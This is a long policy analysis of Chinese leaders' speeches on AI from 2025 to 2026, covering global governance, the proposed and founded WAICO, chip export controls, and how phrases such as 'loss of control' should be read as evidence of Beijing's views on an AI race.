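Li returned to the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. Earlier that week, Dawn reported, the Trump administration had released a plan to export more American AI to allies and keep the American edge over China. Li spoke more bluntly than he had a year before. He said that if countries resorted to technological monopolies and blockages, AI would become "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises". The quotation follows the translation in Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*; Cyprus Mail's *China's premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) uses "exclusive game" instead of "preserve". He also listed a shortage of chips and restrictions on talent exchange among the obstacles to AI.

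Li did not name the United States, but it was unusual for a premier to tell foreign guests that a shortage of chips was holding AI back.

Li Qiang called global AI governance "fragmented" because countries differ so much in their rules and ideas about regulation, according to w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing*. He proposed a new body, which China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) calls a world AI cooperation organization, or WAICO. Its headquarters might be in Shanghai, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025), and China founded it there a year later.

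The conference also issued the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Several points are about spreading AI to more people and industries through computing infrastructure, data, open-source software and training for developing countries. The plan calls on countries to "reduce and eliminate technical barriers". Its tenth point, on safety, proposes that countries test AI systems for risk, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. The plan does not mention AGI, loss of control or a race between countries. It is a less informative source on the idea of a race than Li's speech, because it is an appeal to every government and company at once.

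The plan's first sentence differs between English versions. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as an international public good. Another translation, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says AI "can also be" one, which matches Xi's wording to the Politburo in April 2025.

The plan supports the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance and backs its scientific panel and global dialogue. It does not mention WAICO, which Li proposed on the same day. A Chinese-hosted organisation could help the UN's work, as the government presumably intends, or draw poorer countries into a forum where China has more influence.

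Xi took up the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. He told the other leaders that AI should benefit people everywhere, and he presented WAICO as a way to provide it as a public good. Trump, the president of the leading AI power, was not there to hear Xi's case for joint governance. He had met Xi in Busan two days earlier and gone home before the leaders' meeting began.

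### AI as "a game of the rich"

Xi in Rio, Ding in Davos and Li in Shanghai repeated the warning that AI could become a game for rich countries. Xi and Ding spoke of rich countries and rich people, while Li spoke of a few countries and a few companies. Li's version fits the AI industry better, since a handful of American firms make much of the most advanced AI.

The claim helps China because it turns a dispute with Washington into a cause that most governments share. China wants chips and many poorer countries want access to AI of any kind, so both can object to a system in which one government decides who may buy what. The approach has had some success at the UN, where more than 140 countries supported China's 2024 resolution on helping countries build AI capabilities. Chinese companies also gain if governments in Africa or Southeast Asia come to rely on their models and data centres.

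There are good reasons to think the leaders may also be sincere. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned the Paris summit about a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", though he was not trying to buy chips. Free models like DeepSeek's lower the cost of AI for people who could not pay for an American service. And China's leaders are old enough to remember when their own country lacked technology that richer countries had.

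China is one of the few countries the warning describes, because it can train advanced models and hardly anyone in its audience can. Applied to China, the warning would also mean that Chinese firms should give up some of their lead. Li offered to share China's advances and promote open-source AI, but he didn't say where the sharing would stop. The Action Plan limits the free flow of technical resources to "non-sensitive" ones. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai addresses the risk on China's side more directly, arguing that help for developing countries should build their own capabilities and avoid creating a new technological dependence.

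### Disorderly competition

Ding's warning covers two dangers. The first is that countries will neglect safety to beat each other, or will turn powerful AI against each other. His comparisons with nuclear weapons and biology suggest that he had this danger in mind. The second is that countries will write incompatible rules, so that companies have to build a different product for each market. This is an ordinary problem of trade and regulation, and is closer to what Li meant by fragmentation.

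A country that is behind benefits if everyone slows down, because it has more time to catch up. China also has a veto on the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly, so it would rather discuss AI at the UN than in a group of American allies. A warning about disorderly competition also puts the blame on whoever is pressing ahead fastest, which in 2025 was the United States.

The best evidence that some Chinese policymakers hold the view sincerely comes from Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who spoke at an event alongside the Paris summit. In *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, she recalled meeting Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in Beijing in 2019. She told them that if countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain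 the upper hand". That was a year after the first Politburo session and well before American controls on advanced AI chips, so she did not invent the argument to get the controls lifted. She has retired from government, though, and in the same remarks she blamed Washington for creating a hostile atmosphere.

China's leaders could sincerely fear an AI race and still be taking part in one. Both governments may prefer to slow down together, but each may stand to suffer most if it slows down alone. A leader in that position could honestly call for joint restraint in every speech and still hurry at home because he doesn't trust the other country to stop. Agreement on rules might persuade him to slow down if each side could check what the other was doing, but China's leaders offer no way to do this in the speeches.

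### Security as a pretext

Xi made the third claim most openly in Lima, to President Biden, who had imposed the controls. Li had made it politely in Shanghai in 2024, when he asked for a non-discriminatory environment. After Li's 2025 speech, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu warned a meeting against "unilateralism and protectionism", according to Firstpost. China has an obvious interest in making this claim, since the controls cost its companies money and slow their research.

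In response, Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the United States restricts only very advanced chips and the machines that make them, a small fraction of trade with China, so that no one can use them against America or its allies. The line between civilian and military use is unclear, because the same chips can train a model that reads X-rays and one that guides drones. An American official can refuse to sell them out of honest concern about the drones, while a Chinese official can honestly believe that the refusal denies hospitals the tools they need.

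Sullivan also said the policy had protected national security "and enhanced our innovation edge", which helps the Chinese case. If officials value controls partly because they keep America ahead, then security is not the only reason for them. Xi made this charge in Lima when he said that neither country should deprive the other of its right to development "so as to maintain its leading status". This seems to me the part of the claim that Xi is most likely to believe, since a man in his position would probably think so even without a foreign audience.

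His government does not apply the principle consistently. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry cited national security when it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers of chips, motors and weapons need. It suspended most of the new measures after Xi met Trump in Busan. China was responding to American restrictions, so the controls do not prove that Xi's complaint in Lima was insincere. But he evidently accepts that a government may withhold technology or materials for security reasons, and disagrees with Washington about when it may do so.

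### What the speeches can show about belief

Each claim would be useful to China whether or not its leaders believed it, so we learn little about what they think when they repeat it abroad. We can learn more by checking whether they say the same thing at home and whether they have lost anything by saying it.

Much of what Ding said about China's aims passes the first test. The State Council's plans for AI Plus are about economic growth and better services, as he said in Davos. Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 cover the risks of AI and include the promise to help poorer countries. Ding's disavowal of excessive competition does worse, since the readout of that session includes an instruction to officials to win an advantage but no warning against competing too hard. The test is weak, however, because Xinhua also publishes its readouts in English, and their editors know that foreigners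 will read them.

Of these texts, the nuclear statement required the largest concession from China, which had resisted it before publicly agreeing. The concession was still small, because Xi gave up nothing that his scientists were working on. The other speeches mainly asked other countries to change. We would learn far more from an offer to let foreign inspectors see how Chinese companies train their largest models.

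These speeches don't rule out that China's leaders believe the first country to reach superintelligence wins permanently. A leader who believed that, and knew his country was behind, would want the United States to slow down, lift its controls and submit to rules in which China had a say, and he would keep quiet about what he thought was at stake. He could have given much the same speeches in Rio and Gyeongju as Xi did. A leader who cared only about trade and standing could have given them too, which makes the absence of AGI from them poor evidence of what Xi believes. Fu Ying told her Paris audience that China pays close attention to international discussion of AGI risks, so Chinese officials knew about the subject but did not raise it in the speeches. They may have thought it was of little interest to governments that still lacked computing power, or they may have left it to scientists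 and retired diplomats.

The texts are better evidence of how much the leaders want to gain diplomatic standing from AI. China sent a vice-premier to Paris, and the premier opened the Shanghai conference two years running. In November 2025 the government submitted Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance to a UN commission (*Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme*, 2025). China also offered to host an international organisation, which needs a building, staff and money for years. A government that expected a single breakthrough to settle everything soon would have less reason to do this, though it might accept a small expense in case it was wrong.

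## Xi's domestic speeches, November 2025 to January 2026

Four weeks after proposing a world AI organisation to APEC leaders in Gyeongju, Xi spoke to the Politburo in Beijing about cleaning up the Chinese internet. Over the next nine weeks he also spoke to ministers and provincial chiefs, and then to the Politburo again, about the industries of the future. AI comes up in all three speeches but is never the main subject, so they show how much attention Xi gives it when he is talking about something else.

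### November 2025: AI and control of the internet

The Politburo held its 23rd study session on 28 November 2025, and Xinhua published the readout the next day. The subject was 网络生态治理, literally "governance of the online ecosystem", which CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2025) shortens to "cyberspace governance". CSET's translators, in their introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), call it internet censorship. That describes a large part of the subject, since Xi wants platforms and bloggers to spread socialist values and "positive energy", but he also wants a crackdown on businesses that profit from "online chaos" (网络乱象) and harm ordinary users.

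AI appears in the sixth of the seven paragraphs on Xi's remarks. He says that AI, big data and other new technologies bring "new challenges" for governing the internet but also provide "supporting conditions". He doesn't explain either phrase, but he probably means that anyone can use AI to write a thousand posts in an hour or fake a video of an official, and that censors can use it to read far more posts than their staff could. Xi then tells officials to encourage new internet technology and find uses for it, and to improve a system of 安全 regulation that grades and sorts what it covers (分级分类). Here 安全 means security, because the rest of the sentence is about protecting networks and data.

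CSET's translators concluded that Xi sees AI as more of an enabler of the Party's control over the internet than a threat to it. The paragraph supports them only weakly, and a leader who feared losing control of online opinion would be unlikely to let Xinhua report that fear. 王 (2025), a Taiwanese political scientist, argues in the commentary *中共第 23次集體學習「加強網絡生態治理」之分析* that the Party has raised network security to the level of regime security. He notes that China's 1.123 billion internet users, nearly 80 per cent of the population, are a market and also matter for social stability.

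In April 2025 Xi discussed AI's risks without mentioning public opinion. In November he connected the two, as the Central Committee had done in 2024 when it put generative AI in its chapter on culture. The readout of the November session presents other countries as partners against online crime and an audience for "China's voice", not as rivals in AI. The session is weak evidence either way about a race. Content rules take up developers' time, and a government that put speed above everything else might relax them, but Xi asked for tighter control. However, most of these rules apply when a company offers a model to the public, so they need not slow the training of a better one.

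### 20 January 2026: the press reports and the official text

On 20 January Xi opened a seminar at the Central Party School on the Fourth Plenum and the coming five-year plan. Li Qiang chaired, and the rest of the Standing Committee attended. The audience included the heads of provinces, ministries, state banks, state companies, leading universities and military units, so most of the people who would carry out an order about AI were present.

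The speech became known abroad for one phrase. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), crediting the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Xi had called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it with the industrial revolution and the early internet. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human* (2026) took the story from Tom's Hardware and ran it under a headline about AI changing the human race.

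The official record consists of Xinhua's readout from the day and the longer text that *Qiushi* printed on 30 April. Neither contains the word 划时代, usually translated as "epoch-making". Xi does not name AI in the readout, as given on *Qiushi*'s website (求是网), and he names it once in the longer text.

| Tom's Hardware on the speech | The *Qiushi* text |
|---|---|
| AI is "epoch-making" | Absent. AI represents "a new round" of technological revolution |
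| Comparisons with the industrial revolution and the early internet | Absent |
| A "whole-of-nation" approach to bottlenecks in technology | Absent. Five-year plans help China to "concentrate strength on big tasks" (集中力量办大事) |
| Officials must not rush in all at once | Present, about "new quality productive forces" (一哄而上、跟风冒进) |
| Provinces should not treat AI as a spending race | Warnings about waste, without naming AI |

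The quotations about not rushing in closely match the *Qiushi* text but are missing from Xinhua's readout. Tom's Hardware published them while the five-year plan was still in preparation, weeks before *Qiushi* printed the speech, so whoever first reported the story must have had a fuller account than the readout. This makes it more likely that Xi did say something like "epoch-making" and that editors later cut it.

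The same article describes Xi discussing quantum computing, biotechnology and technological bottlenecks, which are also missing from the *Qiushi* text. He discussed these subjects with the Politburo ten days later, so reporters may have combined remarks from different occasions. Xi may have used the phrase, but this is unconfirmed, and it would be unwise to base an argument about his beliefs on it.

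### Would "epoch-making" mean a decisive prize?

The single sentence on AI in the text on 求是网 is a better guide. In it, Xi says that the new round of technological revolution, "represented by AI" (以人工智能为代表), is accelerating and producing new ways of making things, living, learning and working (新的生产方式、生活方式、学习方式、工作方式). He says it has helped development in many areas and has also brought "some latent dangers" (一些潜在隐患), so officials have to get better at using the opportunities and avoiding the risks.

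In 求是网's text of the April 2025 readout, Xi spoke only of ways of producing and living. He later added learning and working, which both suit a technology that spreads through ordinary life. His later language on risk was also milder than in April, when he called the risks unprecedented.

AI is one of two examples in this passage of "key factors" that officials should watch. The other is the change from a growing population to a shrinking one, with fewer children and more old people. Xi says that the two factors follow their own paths but are closely connected. He doesn't explain the connection, though the obvious one is that a shrinking population needs higher output per worker. Population decline is a slow change with wide effects, and no country can win it. Pairing it with AI would be odd if Xi thought AI was about to settle the contest between the great powers, although he might well have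 left that out of a lecture on economic planning.

Even if the press report is right that Xi compared AI with the industrial revolution and the internet, the early leaders in both later faced strong competitors. In his 2016 account, Britain led the industrial revolution and the United States later overtook it. American companies led the internet, but Chinese companies still built some of the world's largest internet businesses.

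The industrial revolution has a darker meaning for a Chinese audience. The Party teaches that China missed it and suffered a century of foreign domination as a result, so a leader who invokes it may feel great urgency. But that urgency comes from a fear of missing the revolution altogether, not of coming second. Germany and Japan industrialised after Britain and still became great powers. The winner-take-all view depends on AI being different, so that latecomers cannot catch up. A speaker who compares AI to the industrial revolution is therefore more likely to have a broad economic change in mind, though he may simply be using the grandest comparison available.

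In this speech, Xi says "strategic initiative" (战略主动) comes from building up the domestic market, so that China depends less on demand abroad. He says that China's large population and complete set of industries make its place in world supply chains hard to replace. He does not say that the initiative depends on a lead in AI.

### Haste and thrift in the same speech

Much of the speech is meant to make officials hurry. Xi tells them that science is advancing by leaps and that some of them panic about their own competence (本领恐慌) when they meet anything complicated, and he wants them to study more. He mentions "external suppression and containment" (外部打压遏制) and says the Party must not promote officials who fail to "draw the sword" at critical moments.

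In between, he tells them not to waste money. When they develop "new quality productive forces", they must not crowd in together, follow fashion or drop the old industries they are good at (喜新厌旧). When they build infrastructure, they should compare inputs with outputs, and not build so far ahead of need (过于超前) that much of it is wasted. He also complains about 层层加码, where each level of government raises the target it receives from above. Chongqing had done something like this a month earlier with its targets for AI adoption, though Xi named no city.

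Tom's Hardware's paraphrase, that provinces should not treat AI as an unchecked spending race, is reasonable because AI is the most fashionable of these technologies. The Polish article *Tego się już nie zatrzyma. Chiny mówią, że to epokowy przełom*, published by Telepolis, goes a little further and reports that Xi warned provinces against a race in spending and subsidies. Xi mentions neither a race nor subsidies in these passages of the official text.

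Xi tells officials how to combine haste and thrift: they must do what they ought to do, try hard at what they can do, and never do what they ought not to do (该为的必须为、能为的努力为、不该为的决不为). 人民日报 (2026), the Party's *People's Daily*, printed this rule the next morning as part of the readout. In the longer text, Xi adds that policies differ in where they apply, how fast officials should move and what means they may use.

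For the governor of a coal province, this might mean bringing AI into the mines, because the national energy plan calls for it to take over dangerous work underground. If the province already makes mining machinery, he can try to attract a robotics company. He should not build a large data centre only because the next province has one.

The rule is weak because it leaves the governor to decide which case he is in, and he can damage his career by being timid as well as by being wasteful. If he copies his neighbours, at least nobody can accuse him of falling behind. Xi seems to understand this. He announced a Party-wide campaign for 2026 on the "correct view of achievement" (正确政绩观), and asked for assessments that differ from place to place. He wants to break a cycle he calls 数字出官、官出数字, in which officials are promoted for their figures and make the figures up. This could easily happen with AI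 Plus, because its adoption rate is undefined.

Xi urges restraint in spending and imitation here, but doesn't say how capable Chinese AI should become. His only caution about the technology itself is a short reference to latent dangers. The warnings about waste are modest evidence against a sprint, and they have the same limits as evidence as his question to the provinces in July 2025.

### 30 January 2026: comparative advantage and steady progress

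Ten days later the Politburo held its 24th study session, on "forward-looking planning and development of future industries" (前瞻布局和发展未来产业). Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, gave the lecture. According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), this Politburo had by then devoted about a quarter of its study sessions to technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023. Trivium China concluded that Beijing was "playing a long game".

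The fields Xi names are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G. He does not name large language models, probably because officials consider them an existing industry. His remarks about pace therefore apply directly to robots, but only by analogy to chatbots and their successors.

In the headline Xi calls for China to "leverage comparative advantage" (发挥比较优势), which the introduction to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2026) changes to "competitive advantages". A country has a competitive advantage in what it does better than its rivals, while its comparative advantage is in whatever it does best relative to its own other options. A country whose chips lag badly and whose robots lag slightly would have a comparative advantage in robots. Xi uses the phrase right after an instruction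 to start from "objective conditions", telling officials to choose what suits their circumstances and each region to choose something different.

The rest of the advice on pace is equally patient. The headline also includes 稳中求进, "pursue progress while maintaining stability", and in the text Xi wants officials to cultivate industries in stages (梯度培育). In the newsletter Sinocism's English version, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), he tells them to proceed "from the easier to the harder and from the near to the far" (先易后难、由近及远). He also wants them to explore several technical routes, change course when necessary, and stop any one industry from charging ahead alone (防止单兵突进). A leader who thought that one very difficult technology would decide everything would want to tackle the difficult part first.

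Xi is impatient only about dependence on foreign technology. He wants the "chokepoint" problems solved "as soon as possible" (尽快), and he calls for "extraordinary measures" only for this purpose. He explicitly makes chokepoints the present task and basic research the long-term one. Like the Central Committee's similar language of October 2025, this fits a government that mainly fears being cut off from foreign technology, though better chips would be just as useful in a race for AGI.

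The longer text is also more confident and more candid than the readout. Xi says that China's future industries have reached the world's "first tier" (全球第一梯队) and that in more and more fields China is "running alongside" others (并跑) or even "running in the lead" (领跑). He adds that it still has plenty of weak spots. Xinhua's readout contains neither claim, only "positive momentum". In April 2025, speaking of AI alone, he had told officials to face the gaps. The metaphor is certainly one of a race, but a race with many events, where a country can be ahead in some and behind in others, and can change places.

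Xi calls the large state companies the "national team" and wants them to be a main force in future industries, but he also wants to cultivate many small technology firms and start-ups. He says that companies' step-by-step breakthroughs have driven the rise of many of these industries.

### Technology slipping out of control

Xi's last point on 30 January is about governance. He wants future industries to be 放得活 and 管得好, which CSIS translates as "flexible deregulation" and "effective oversight". "Deregulation" is too strong, because the first phrase means leaving companies enough freedom to be lively. The second means managing them well. Xi warns against government departments issuing conflicting policies, and reminds leading officials that without understanding new technology they are like the blind men feeling an elephant (盲人摸象).

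He then asks for a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for all the future industries. He had asked for the same system for AI in April 2025, but without naming any dangers. The January text on 求是网 ties the system to the dangers that Xinhua's readout left out, from technology out of control (技术失控) to misuse of data. The word 安全 in this passage probably means both safety and security, since a technology that escapes control is a safety problem and misused data is mostly a security problem.

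技术失控 could refer to runaway AI, particularly as embodied AI is on the list of industries, but Chinese speakers also use 失控 of a skidding car or an epidemic. In biomanufacturing it could mean an engineered microbe that escapes from a plant, and in brain implants a device that its user cannot switch off. Xi gives no example, and he first publicly used the phrase about AI itself in July 2026. The January text does show that he was willing to put loss of control first among the risks of new technology when he spoke to the Politburo, and that *Qiushi*'s editors were willing to print it four months later.

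## Xi's two speeches of July 2026

Xi spoke about AI twice in nine days in July 2026, first to Chinese scientists in Beijing and then to an international audience in Shanghai. Xinhua published both speeches in full on the day he gave them, so for once we can compare what he told each audience without relying on a summary or waiting for *Qiushi* to print the text.

### The scientists' meeting on 8 July

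About 4,300 people gathered in the Great Hall of the People for a meeting that combined the national science awards, the assemblies of the academies of sciences and engineering, and the congress of the China Association for Science and Technology. Li Qiang presided and the whole Standing Committee attended. A conference in June 2024 had the same format, according to Bishop's *Xi on Science and Technology; PBoC Q2 Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2026). Global Times' *Lithium battery, radar pioneers win China's top science award* (2026) reports that the two top prizes went to a pioneer of lithium batteries and a designer of airborne radar.

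In Xinhua's Chinese text, Xi says that China is changing ever faster from a participant in world science into a "pioneer and leader" (开拓者、引领者). AI comes first in his list of fields with major original results since 2024. He also says that original innovation is still weak in some fields and that too much research money produces too little.

In one long sentence, Xi describes AI as having data, computing power and algorithms as its key ingredients, and theoretical breakthroughs in neuroscience, cognitive science, computing and mathematics, and in work that crosses between them, as its foundations. Its hallmark is that advances arrive in groups (群体性突破) and spread widely through the economy. He doesn't mention AGI, and he would probably have defined the field differently if he had one decisive system in mind. But the audience was full of academicians from every discipline, so including neuroscience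 and mathematics was also a courtesy to them.

The next sentence, 形势催人，也逼人, is striking. A fair translation would be "the situation is hurrying us along, and also bearing down on us". The verb 催 means to hurry someone, as an editor does with a late author, and 逼 is stronger, meaning to force or corner someone.

Xi doesn't say who or what is doing the pressing. It could be the United States, or it could be a technological revolution that China might miss, as the Party teaches that China missed the industrial one. The second reading is slightly more likely, because he goes straight on to a "historic opportunity", faster progress towards self-reliance, and the goal of making China a leading country in science and technology by 2035. That goal is nine years away and covers all of science.

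Many readers would have missed the sentence. State television's summary of the meeting mentions neither the pressure nor AI. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) mentions the opportunity and the 2035 goal, but not AI or the pressure. The full text was public the same day, so the editors can't have been hiding the phrase. AI was one subject among many, and they presumably saw it that way.

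### What Xi asked of the scientists

Xi made six demands, and the first was for better-organised research. He said the state should use the new whole-nation system to plan major projects together in eight fields: AI, quantum technology, life sciences, integrated circuits, advanced manufacturing, and the exploration of the deep sea, deep space and the deep earth. In October 2025 the Central Committee had called for "unconventional measures" on chips and several other technologies, but not on AI models. In this speech Xi listed AI first among the fields for state projects. This is a small step towards concentrating resources on AI, but a plan that also covers seven other fields is far from a single-minded drive. In the same passage he again told regions not to chase fashionable subjects.

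His second demand was that research serve industry. He called the low rate at which discoveries become products a persistent and prominent problem, and he wanted investors to back young, small companies for the long term.

Much of the rest concerns money and careers. China's spending on research and development grew by about 10 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, reaching 2.8 per cent of GDP and for the first time exceeding the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Xi calls this hard-won, then complains of waste, duplicated projects and corruption in equipment purchases. He wants stable support for young researchers and doesn't want institutions to set pay by academic titles, which Chinese scientists call "hats" (帽子).

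Xi gave the academicians in the hall reason to expect stricter audits of their grants, but he did not make clear what kind of AI he wanted them to build. He was in a hurry, but mostly to improve the research system.

Ethics and safety came sixth and last. Xi said that the "double-edged sword" effect (双刃剑) of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more apparent. He asked for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, and the usual monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted better protection for "key sites and facilities", which suggests that 安全 (safety or security) includes guarding laboratories as well as preventing accidents. He did not use the phrase "loss of control".

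### Shanghai, 17 July: openness

Shanghai has hosted the World AI Conference since 2018, but Xi had never attended before 2026 (ul Khaliq, 2026). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute, a German think tank on China, explains that his appearance mattered to specialists because outsiders had previously seen only summaries of his fullest remarks on AI.

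He began by saying that young scholars at Dartmouth, in New Hampshire, had first proposed the idea of AI seventy years earlier. He then compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Press reports had attributed a similar comparison to him in January, but the official text did not support them. He asked four questions, the first about how humans should get along with machines that "begin to think", and then made four points.

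Xi's first speech was about openness. He called AI a new engine of growth that was moving from the "digital world" into the "physical world". He wanted countries to seize a rare historic opportunity by encouraging open source and sharing. Days earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), it is the largest model anyone can download.

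Visitors to the exhibition seem to have been more interested in robots than in large models. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, saw crowds around the humanoid robots, while the stand of the model developer Moonshot was rather bare. HK01's *中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026), which reprints a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉淵潭天), a social media account of the state broadcaster, also found that large models were no longer the main topic. Its writer says that the industry is "accelerating towards" AGI, which Xi did not discuss, but doubts that the most extreme technology would bring growth to every country. He quotes the American writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that the industry can't keep adding ever more computing power, data and energy.

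### Inherent and secondary risks

Xi's second point was that AI should be a "trusted tool" for humanity and that countries should take seriously its 内生和衍生风险. The official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), translates this as "inherent and secondary risks that AI may trigger".

内生 means growing from within, and covers risks such as a model inventing an answer or behaving in a way its makers did not intend. 衍生 means derived or spun off, and covers what follows when people use AI, such as fraud or lost jobs. "Secondary" is misleading if it suggests that these risks matter less, and "derivative" would be closer. The word "may" is also an addition, since the Chinese refers to the risks that AI triggers.

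Xi doesn't define either term or give an example, so we can infer only that he, or whoever drafted the speech, thinks some of the danger lies in the technology itself. He was less specific with the Politburo in April 2025, when he called the risks unprecedented without sorting them into types. He then repeats his April 2025 request for laws, monitoring and emergency response, this time to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control", a phrase close to one in his 2023 initiative.

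Xi ends the same point by calling on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above others'. He made this argument about chips in Lima in 2024, but the Yuyuan Tantian commentary applies it mainly to governments that ban foreign AI models and widen their security reviews. It argues that blocking foreign technology doesn't keep out the risks of algorithms, and that testing systems together would be safer. Following this advice would also help Chinese companies sell models abroad. The argument is sound for some dangers, since a hacking tool released in one country works in every other, but it is weaker for a government that fears spying through a foreign model in its own power grid.

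### Civilisations and global rules

Xi's third point, on respect for civilisations, is the least technical. He says that AI should not erode the diversity of cultures, and that people should "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". He is talking about culture, though an AI researcher might take the phrase to mean alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. He describes a garden in which each civilisation keeps its own beauty.

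There is a technical problem behind it. Developers filter the text they train models on, keeping what they consider good. The Yuyuan Tantian commentary points out that if the leading countries alone decide what counts as good, the filter may discard oral traditions and small languages as noise. China's economic planning agency released an action plan at the conference that proposes jointly building multilingual text collections.

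Johanna Costigan, now at DigiChina, doubts that China would apply the principle to itself. Taiwan is training a language model on its own government data, indigenous languages and traditional characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. She also thinks Americans would be wrong to dismiss the passage, because Xi was addressing the many countries that have no leading AI company, to whom the offer probably matters more.

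Xi's fourth point was global governance. He repeated his April 2025 call to align strategies, rules and standards and to agree on a framework soon. He said the United Nations should play an "important role" (重要作用), whereas Ding Xuexiang had said in Davos in 2025 that it should play the central role. The change in wording may mean nothing, but Xi made it on the day he celebrated a new organisation based in Shanghai.

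Xi also warned against "new historical injustice" in AI. The Yuyuan Tantian writer explains that countries with an early lead in models, computing power and data will try to use rules to make that lead permanent. He answers that rules are not first come, first served (規則不是先到先得). This explanation comes closer to describing a lasting prize than anything Xi said, but the prize comes from writing the rules, which other countries can refuse to accept.

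### WAICO and the other promises

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July, a year after Li Qiang proposed the organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi had used the same three words about China's own AI in April 2025.

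China is one of the 29. Xinhua named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the others. The Arabic news site Arab48 adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. With Russia that makes 28, so China is presumably the 29th. On this count, neither the United States nor any member of the European Union joined. More than 140 countries had supported China's 2024 UN resolution on building AI capabilities, and most of them did not sign in Shanghai. Supporting a resolution takes less commitment than joining an organisation, though, and some governments may need longer to join.

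António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and says that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. His presence and remarks gave the new body some of the UN's standing. Xinhua's reports on the signing do not mention a budget, voting rules or any power to inspect AI systems. As announced, WAICO looks like a place to arrange projects and discuss rules, without the power to enforce limits on anyone's research.

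Xi made three further promises for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries on AI training courses and seminars.
- Centres for cooperation on applying AI, set up with six groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.
- An AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. It is called MAZU, after the goddess who protects sailors.

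The training is modest. If about 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each could send seven or eight people a year. The weather system may do more good, since a day's warning of a storm saves lives even in a country with no AI industry. All three promises are about using AI. Xi did not offer advanced chips, which China itself lacks, or places on the teams that train China's best models.

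### Loss of control

Near the end of the address, Xi mentions "loss of control" (失控), a phrase that specialists noticed. The Chinese text reads 防范失控的措施越要及时完善, which the official English version gives as "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had applied 技术失控 ("technological loss of control") to a group of future industries.

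In Chinese, the sentence follows the pattern 越……越……, "the more … the more …". The faster AI advances, the more firmly people must fix its direction, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve the measures against loss of control. The English version loses this logic and presents fast progress only as background. Xi makes fast progress the reason for more caution, where someone who believed in a winner-take-all race might have treated it as a reason to accept more risk.

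It is less clear what he thinks might escape control. The subject of the sentence is the development of AI technology, so 失控 could mean a system that resists its operators, or a technology that spreads and does harm faster than governments can respond. Earlier in the speech, the call for human control directly follows a warning about abuse, which slightly favours the second meaning. Arcesati thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems themselves going wrong, and reads the mention of inherent risks as a hint that Xi may worry about flaws in how models are built. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the concern about alignment that dominates AI safety debates abroad.

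The Party's explanation hardly mentions loss of control. Two days after the address, 求是网's commentary on the fast and steady horse listed biased algorithms, people seeing only one kind of opinion, and misused data. It asked for risks to be controllable but did not repeat the term 失控 (loss of control). It added that "stability without speed is stagnation" and that speed without stability is recklessness. The Party's 2024 study guide also emphasized everyday harms. If Xi wanted officials to prepare for AI that escapes human control, the writers who explain his speeches to them had not yet said so.

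### The *Qiushi* essay on human control

On 16 July, the day before the address, *Qiushi* published Wen Ping's (文平) essay *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a human tool"), available on 求是网. Wen quotes Xi's 8 July remark about the double-edged sword, so the editors must have finished the piece in the week before the conference. Xi's phrase "trusted tool" may come from the same preparation.

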